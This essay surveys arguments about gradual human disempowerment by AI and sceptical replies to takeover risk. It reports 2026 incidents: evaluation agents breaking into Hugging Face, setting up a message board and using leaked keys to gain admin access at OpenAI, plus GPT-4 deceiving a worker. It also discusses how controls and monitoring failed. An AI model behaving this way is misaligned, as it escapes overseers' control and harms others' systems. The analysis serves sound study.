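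Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. Because these governments depend little on taxes, their citizens take less part in politics. The governments can also use the resource income to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison is useful but limited. Norway is rich in oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Using data going back to 1800, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic over time. However, every oil state still needs people to run its ministries, police and army, and a state that replaced them with AI would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

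The army matters because soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons that always obeyed would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grew. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to understand their rights.

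*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI use early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Starting early could help get the money to people, but it would not prevent the dependence in the example, because the tax itself makes the government rely on AI firms.

### Culture

Ideas and habits, including many harmful ones, survive if people copy them. But an idea that harms its followers badly enough tends to run out of followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

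Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of how AI could affect which ideas survive. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A user then found that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. The harm was small, and Sydney spread mainly because people found it entertaining, so this is weak evidence that culture could evolve without people. But it does show that a pattern of behaviour can reappear in new models without anyone intending it.

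People could also choose AI culture because they like it. AI companions, for example, have unlimited patience, which few friends have. Human culture might flourish and still lose influence, much as many Indigenous peoples in North America have new tools for making and sharing their art but remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### How one loss weakens the other defences

Governments restrain companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to fix another often moves the problem. In the worked example, the government made up for lost wages, but it gained economic power over its citizens just as it came to need them less. If it also restricted AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government, but this would help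 less if voters got most of their opinions from AI systems.

Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on preventing a reversal. Tobacco companies similarly spent decades using their money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking.

These links can also protect people. Citizens with money and good information can defend their right to vote, and they can vote to protect their money. The argument therefore also depends on the incentives to replace people affecting the economy, the state and culture at about the same time. This is plausible if one technology can do all three kinds of work, but nobody has shown that the links would be too weak to protect people.

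### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Suppose every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A supermarket could use one to cut costs and shed staff, a ministry could use one to process claims, and a party could use one to win votes by learning which messages work best on lonely people. Most owners are organisations that compete with others, so each has a reason to hand over a little more to AI. Rob Wiblin interviewed *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author David Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours and, in his summary, Duvenaud thinks ordinary competition would produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned.

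This argument also differs from the usual worry about unemployment. A basic income could replace the wages of people who lose their jobs, but it would not replace the bargaining power that came from being needed. Someone could live comfortably on public payments and still be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if people had no other income, the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more, and many would feel forced to become something like full-time activists.

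People can rely on machines without being disempowered, since they often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. In the worked example, the test would be whether citizens could still vote out the government and change how it spent the AI money.

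### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, wrote one of the most detailed critiques of this view in 2025, though he called it rough notes. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that wages might disappear but points out that people would still own the companies and the machines. The owners would receive the income and could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate in a few people's hands. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

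Defenders reply that ownership is less secure than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Legal title can also outlast real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends them. Both examples are imperfect. The entrepreneurs were people, and English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which is closer to an ordinary takeover than to a gradual loss of control.

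Davidson seems right that the argument is much stronger for most people losing control than for everyone losing it. That is little comfort to anyone who lives on wages, but it means some people might keep enough power to change course if they wanted to.

The same disagreement arises over whether voting would keep people in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could hold money and pay for harm. It considers the objection that such companies might come to control much of the economy, and answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the wealth. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls this kind of confidence "simply delusional", because democracies already fail to hold economic power to account.

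That goes too far, since democracies have broken up monopolies and built welfare states. But they did so when they needed people as workers and soldiers, so their record doesn't show what voters could achieve if they were no longer needed.

### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Davidson's other main objection is that AI could help people notice the drift. If developers had solved alignment, leaders could ask a truthful AI system, more capable than any human adviser, whether their plans would cause them to lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people would need to agree to slow down. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who breaks a deal can expect to face consequences later.

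Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) considers a version of this idea in which every citizen has a personal AI adviser. He thinks this would help a little, but companies and governments would have better advisers. At present, someone suing a large company can sometimes outwit it, because the company is limited by the abilities of the people it employs. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to a company's far more expensive system. The company's systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal advisers would represent people with different goals. Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

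This is a good reply about ordinary citizens but a weaker one about the leaders Davidson has in mind, who could get the best advice available. They would find it hard to act on a warning, because slowing down would still put them at a disadvantage while rivals carried on.

### Whether people would resist

The paper says little about why the people with the most to lose would fail to stop the process. Davidson looks for specific cases in which competition would make leaders accept something disastrous, such as an end to food production, and finds none. He adds that a slow process gives people time to study it and respond.

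Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from the social sciences, arguing that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. History suggests they would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI threatens now include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

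Resistance seems likely, but it may not succeed. The loom-breakers failed, while American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed them. This supports the idea that people's power depends on being needed, and it suggests that resistance will work best early. Comparing countries could show which policies protect people, but careful countries could also fall behind economically. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies might end up being those whose people have the least power. They suggest taxing AI revenue, limiting what AI systems may own and requiring human oversight, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because each one reduces profit and so gives people a reason to evade it.

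Davidson himself describes more specifically how coordination could fail. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who hand more over to AI get richer than their neighbours, and they come to believe whatever justifies doing so, for example that an AI system's projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. They prefer AI products that play down the danger, so companies sell such products. Cautious people start fewer companies and own less each year. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still worries more about power-seeking AI and human power grabs.

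### The view that replacement need not be a loss

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent. An aligned AI that still served people might run things better, much as adults make better decisions than a ten-year-old. Chin and colleagues similarly allow that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems that serve it.

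A small minority goes further and holds that machines could replace people without anything important being lost. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the title phrase to describe future machines. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that people should give them every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, was inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to be horrified by these successors or proud of them as offspring.

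Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Sutton's first premise, that nobody is in charge, describes a failure of coordination that people might be able to fix. The comparison with children also depends on the successors having lives worth living. Bostrom imagined a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that kept growing and inventing after competition had eliminated consciousness, so that nobody was left to enjoy its technology.

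Machine successors would also displace people alive today. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that keeping a "legacy human" alive might come to seem irresponsible if the same resources could run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. Even someone who would welcome machine successors has a reason to oppose unplanned succession, because competition would then select the successors for productivity, whether or not they were conscious or kind.

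## The view that a takeover is unlikely

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that this and other warnings from inside the industry revived a long-running debate about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Some skeptics doubt that AI systems would seek that much power, others doubt that they could get it, and others doubt that today's methods will produce systems capable enough to try.

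### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument from instrumental convergence conflates several claims. As an example against it, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The most modest claim, which he calls goal realization, is that some things, such as money or computing power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to seek those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they are likely to seek them to such an extent that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

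Bostrom moves in a single sentence from the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals (goal realization) to the claim that they are likely to pursue it (goal pursuit). Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. The claim that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe (catastrophic goal pursuit) needs much more support still. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a mild way of pursuing power, but few people rob banks, and very few try to rule the world, which most don't even find appealing.

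Misalignment could remove the scruples that hold people back, but only if it were severe. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. An agent might care far too little about people losing power, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighed everything people would lose. He thinks known training failures are far milder than this, and he expects them to become rarer as developers train systems in more varied environments.

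Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence because a model may not act in line with what it writes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* points out that a language model might express a desire for power merely because its training data contains similar text. A refusal could arise the same way. A model can learn what a decent answer looks like without learning anything that restrains it when it has tools and a difficult task. Thorstad himself notes that a system hoping to disempower people would be unlikely to benefit from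 telling them.

### Why Thorstad thinks the theorems fall short

Under Turner's theorem, roughly, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that this would help explain why people might struggle to switch off an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity, but not why an agent would want to do so. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense. They define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wanted to save whales would seek power too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could leave an agent with fewer options, since it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

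Thorstad shows how easily developers could reverse the counting argument. In the earlier example, three of the four end states required staying on. Suppose developers replaced the fourth, Off, with nine harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep in slightly different ways. Nine of the twelve end states would then be harmless, so an optimal agent with random rewards would choose to count sheep 75% of the time. Thorstad calls his version of these sheep-counting states Dreamland.

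If the counting argument works, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it seems obvious that a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly equivalent, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad is more sympathetic to this second answer, which undermines the original theorem as a prediction about shutdown.

He also doubts that counting the values an agent could have shows which ones it is likely to have. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of ranking those four options would make him a criminal, but his upbringing didn't set his preferences at random, so it isn't luck that he obeys the law. Training is imperfect, but it doesn't set an AI system's preferences at random either.

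### Tarsney's reply

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is the best answer to this critique and discusses an earlier version of it. Tarsney, also a philosopher, agrees that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions and tries to improve on them. He imagines an agent that chooses whatever gives it the best result on average, by its own values, and an observer who knows nothing about those values. He defines the agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes. He proves that, under several precise versions of this definition, an agent with random values is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

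He also proves that such comparisons sometimes fail. For example, if a restaurant picks one of four dishes at random, a diner might be able either to strike one dish off the menu, which leaves each of the others with a one-in-three chance, or to raise one dish's chance to a half, which leaves each of the others with one in six. A diner who hates only one dish should strike it off, while a diner who likes only one should raise its chance. Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts what a diner whose tastes are unknown will choose.

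This problem is smaller when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent of the kind Tarsney studies would find that attractive, unless it expected to do very well without such power or to lose a great deal by trying to get it. Thorstad's bank robber gets some cash but still has to live among other people. An agent that controlled everything could use its power for all its goals at once, so it would have to give up much less. Tarsney thinks the theory is less predictive in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

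Tarsney allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but to an observer who knows nothing about its values, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. Thorstad would answer that developers know something about those values because they train these systems on human writing and correct them. The two disagree more about how much training can teach than about logic, and Tarsney says he isn't sure that alignment will be hard.

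Thorstad is right that the theorems don't prove agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power, but that doesn't show they won't. His scruples about bank robbery are evidence about people, and only tests of AI agents that have something to gain can show whether they have scruples too. Tarsney adds that the burden of proof is lower than it looks, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is reason enough to worry.

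### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mostly leave AI's motives aside. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society but object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

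Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case against a takeover by distinguishing capability from power. An AI system may be very good at designing drugs, but it still needs a laboratory, trial patients and a regulator's approval before it changes anything. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, though they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

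They also think adoption is slow. Companies have to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point from the year before. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

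Even where companies do adopt AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to far outperform people at relatively few kinds of thinking. Chess is one, because massive computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much is unpredictable for anyone. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, replied that there is no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing AI with trained people who use computers, including AI tools. That is a fair answer about forecasting, but their prediction about persuasion looks weaker, since a company can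 try millions of messages on real users and keep the ones that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important argument about a takeover is that people can control AI by restricting and monitoring what it does, whether or not it has the right goals. A bank manages cashiers in much the same way. It doesn't have to know whether a cashier is honest, because it can limit how much cash she handles, record her transactions and ask someone else to count the till. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and would not require scientific breakthroughs.

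### How the events of 2026 bear on their case

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 directly tested that last claim, and OpenAI's controls failed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, about a week after most of the agents had stopped. It found out because agents in a separate evaluation had used keys that the first group left in a shared store to gain administrator access to OpenAI's computers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), commentators asked why OpenAI lacked better monitoring and why it didn't stop the evaluation when it discovered that the agents had set up a message board.

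That September, Kapoor and Narayanan responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions, and they say known methods would have prevented the attack. But they add that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem" and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in control. They want research on better methods, usable tools built from existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

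This is a real change from a year earlier. Their view still holds if the July attack was mainly a failure to use known methods, which is plausible. However, the bank comparison assumes that the bank checks its cash, and one of the world's leading AI companies failed to make the equivalent checks. Competition gives its rivals similar reasons to skip precautions. Anyone who relies on ordinary institutions to prevent a takeover therefore has to explain what would make those institutions do their job.

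The attack more clearly supports the distinction between capability and power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents reached outside networks but never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. They were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have turned them off if it had known what they were doing.

That might not be true next time. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that to shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it was running on and have a way to force that hardware off. An agent might run in a country that refused to help. In July, OpenAI took a week to trace the harm even though it owned the hardware.

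Slow adoption offers less protection than it first seems to. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as banning the release of some models. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means strengthening many defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on keeping a technology secret. Their concession was about human criminals, but it also applies to AI agents that break into systems, such as OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face without needing the company to adopt them.

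Slow adoption gives people more time to notice a gradual loss of control, but it may not give them a reason to stop it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* describes an AI system that makes most decisions in place of Apple's Tim Cook, which the essay believes Narayanan expects, and asks what role human brains would then have left. If most chief executives reached that position over 30 years, the change would be slow, but people might still be unable to reverse it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly, but rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

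### Doubts about today's methods

Yann LeCun maintains that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, will not reach human-level intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of system.

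One of his arguments is that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If every word a model produces has a small chance *e* of taking its answer off course for good, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, a 100-word answer has about a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-word answer has almost none, so longer plans would almost always fail.

LeCun also thinks text provides too little knowledge about the world. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through her eyes as the largest language models had in training. In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), he proposed a system that would learn how the world works, predict what its actions would do and choose among them according to objectives set by its designers. He expects designers to be able to include safety among those objectives.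 He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019) that evolution gave animals their drive to survive and dominate, and that machines have no such history.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put 0 at the end. Marcus thinks reliable AI will need explicit rules and symbols as well as neural networks, and in 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

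Recent results, such as the rapid gains on the freelance jobs that Christiano cited, are hard to reconcile with a wall in AI progress. LeCun's formula also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but an agent writing software can run the program, see it fail and try again. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92, with a budget of 2.6 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised the claim, noting that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google released neither the code nor any check that the agents hadn't copied it. But they counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

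The doubts still have some force. The systems still fail most of those freelance jobs, and software is unusually easy for a machine to check. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports, based on two case studies, that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. An intelligence explosion would require automating that work. LeCun could still be right that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence.

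But developers now combine language models with reinforcement learning, tools and programs that run code. Marcus argued in 2025 that models using such programs vindicated his call for a hybrid approach. If he is right, the industry has already started to fix the weakness he identified. A takeover by a hybrid system, or by the kind of system LeCun is trying to build, would be just as serious. Their criticism is therefore a better reason to expect the danger later than to rule it out.

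### Whether anyone has described a credible catastrophe

Another reason Marcus doubts the most extreme warnings is that, in his view, no one has given a credible account of how AI could cause human extinction in the near term. He still signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he has warned that criminals or terrorists could use even quite unreliable AI to do enormous damage. But killing everyone is much harder than killing many people, since people live on every continent and on remote islands, and some would probably survive even a terrible war or pandemic.

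Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also demands detail. Its two authors, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They found that the new risks usually looked more like old ones than people admitted, and that the sensible remedies were less drastic. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, though they accept that software can do terrible damage without it.

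Defenders of the takeover argument often answer that a beginner can't describe how a chess grandmaster will beat her but can still be sure of losing. The comparison is fair only if AI systems become that much more capable than people, which Marcus doubts. A better answer is that a takeover, as Christiano defines it, doesn't require extinction. Amodei's warning about the internet didn't involve killing anyone either. So Marcus's objection is strong against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect everyone to die, but much weaker against Christiano.

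### Which premises the sceptics reject

Thorstad challenges the usual support for two of Carlsmith's premises, alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that some AI systems will be misaligned and do harm, but they reject the disempowerment premise because they expect people to contain the harm before it spreads to the whole of society. LeCun rejects the possibility premise for systems built on language models alone, and the alignment difficulty premise for the systems he hopes to build. Marcus also doubts the possibility premise in the near term, but he largely accepts alignment difficulty, since he thinks today's models are unreliable and hard to constrain. His point about extinction does not refute Carlsmith's final premise, because Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe even if people survive.

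Some of these objections conflict. Thorstad takes comfort from how well language models understand morality and instructions, but Marcus and LeCun doubt that they understand much. If the models do understand, capable agents may arrive sooner than Marcus and LeCun expect. If they don't, Thorstad has less reason to think that a badly worded goal would do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a company can restrict an agent without knowing what it understands, but it does depend on companies imposing those restrictions.

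## The view that present harms, such as loss of privacy, should come first

Some critics care more about the present effects of talking about an AI takeover than about whether one could happen. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She argues, along with the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, that companies are already hurting people with AI, and that talk of machines seizing power helps those companies avoid blame.

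### Harms that have already happened

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna list wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph to video of a shoplifter. Gebru had already helped show that face-analysis software could work much worse for some people than for others. In "Gender Shades" (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

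Companies often build these products from information that people never agreed to give them. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face search engine, which it sold to police forces. In a DAIR statement (2023), Gebru, Bender and two colleagues accuse AI developers of "massive data theft". In 2026, Bender's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, urged patients to refuse when doctors ask to record their appointments, and criticised Seattle's use of AI to process emergency calls.

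Bender and Hanna add that AI harms workers in ways its users rarely see. Contractors label disturbing material so that chatbots won't repeat it, and the work is often traumatic and badly paid. Employers also lay off staff and rehire them at lower pay to correct what the software produces.

Gebru and her colleagues also object to describing software as if it had a will of its own, because this shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. For example, one could say of the Medicare break-in that an agent broke into a government server, or that OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards. Both descriptions are true, but only the second identifies anyone who could have acted differently.

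### Whether takeover talk serves the companies

When a company warns that its product might end the world, it also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's view that such warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Similarly, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru thinks OpenAI uses difficult mathematical results to impress people who can't judge them, and that politicians then write bad laws based on press releases without asking mathematicians.

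The best evidence for this charge is a story about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model had pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a freelance worker to solve a test meant to keep bots off websites. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold the story as a warning. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's account left out the testers' prompts and interventions, which made the model look more independent than it was.

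A warning that is useful to a company can still be true. Many people who gave such warnings, including Turing and Wiener, had nothing to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Companies that warn of catastrophe also sometimes oppose laws meant to prevent it. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models.

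The charge that companies' warnings are marketing can also become impossible to disprove. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called this kind of announcement a way to manufacture public trust. If critics treat a company's warnings as marketing and its silence as concealment, nothing it says could count in its favour. Outsiders can avoid this problem by judging evidence such as server logs and giving little weight to anyone's stated fears.

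### Three claims that often appear together

Critics who want present harms to come first may be making any of three independent arguments: that a takeover is unlikely, that present harms have a stronger moral claim, or that attention to a takeover leaves less for other problems.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, argues in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that misinformation is a serious danger but extinction is not a credible one. She recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though the model now seems quaint. Bender and Hanna went further in 2023, comparing language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random. That comparison is now unconvincing, because a device that answers at random could not have gained access to the Medicare server. But someone who thinks a takeover is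 quite likely can still accept everything Bender and Hanna say about wrongful arrests.

The moral claim is that people who are suffering now should have priority. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the DAIR statement, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Part of the case is about fairness, because the people harmed are often poor or already face discrimination, while others profit. The case is also practical, because some present harms have known remedies, while nobody knows which measures would prevent a takeover. For example, police can stop arresting people based on a face match alone, as Detroit agreed to do when it settled with Williams in 2024.

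In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If everyone on Earth had a 1% chance of dying in a single AI disaster, the expected death toll would be about 80 million. This is a good reason not to ignore the risk, but a city still owes compensation to a man it wrongly arrested. A government can pay it and also investigate a small chance of disaster, unless doing one prevents the other.

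### The experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about existential risk crowds out public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

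One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

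In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely. Reading about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. If those headlines distracted people, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. The results for those ratings were mixed:

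| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines, compared with no headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
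| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will produce some differences by luck. The one result that supports the idea of distraction, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, has a P-value just above 0.05. It did not reappear in the third experiment, though that experiment included no British participants.

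*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates these results by treating them as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines once, and years of alarming news might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon or a funder with one grant to give has to choose between them. The critics mostly have these choices in mind.

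### Lawmakers' time and research money

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that public and political attention is limited, so attention given to one future is taken from something else. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, and that SB 1047 dealt with models more advanced than any then known. They also cite Vice President JD Vance's ties to technology investors as one way existential risk reached the centre of American policy. That example is weak, because Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

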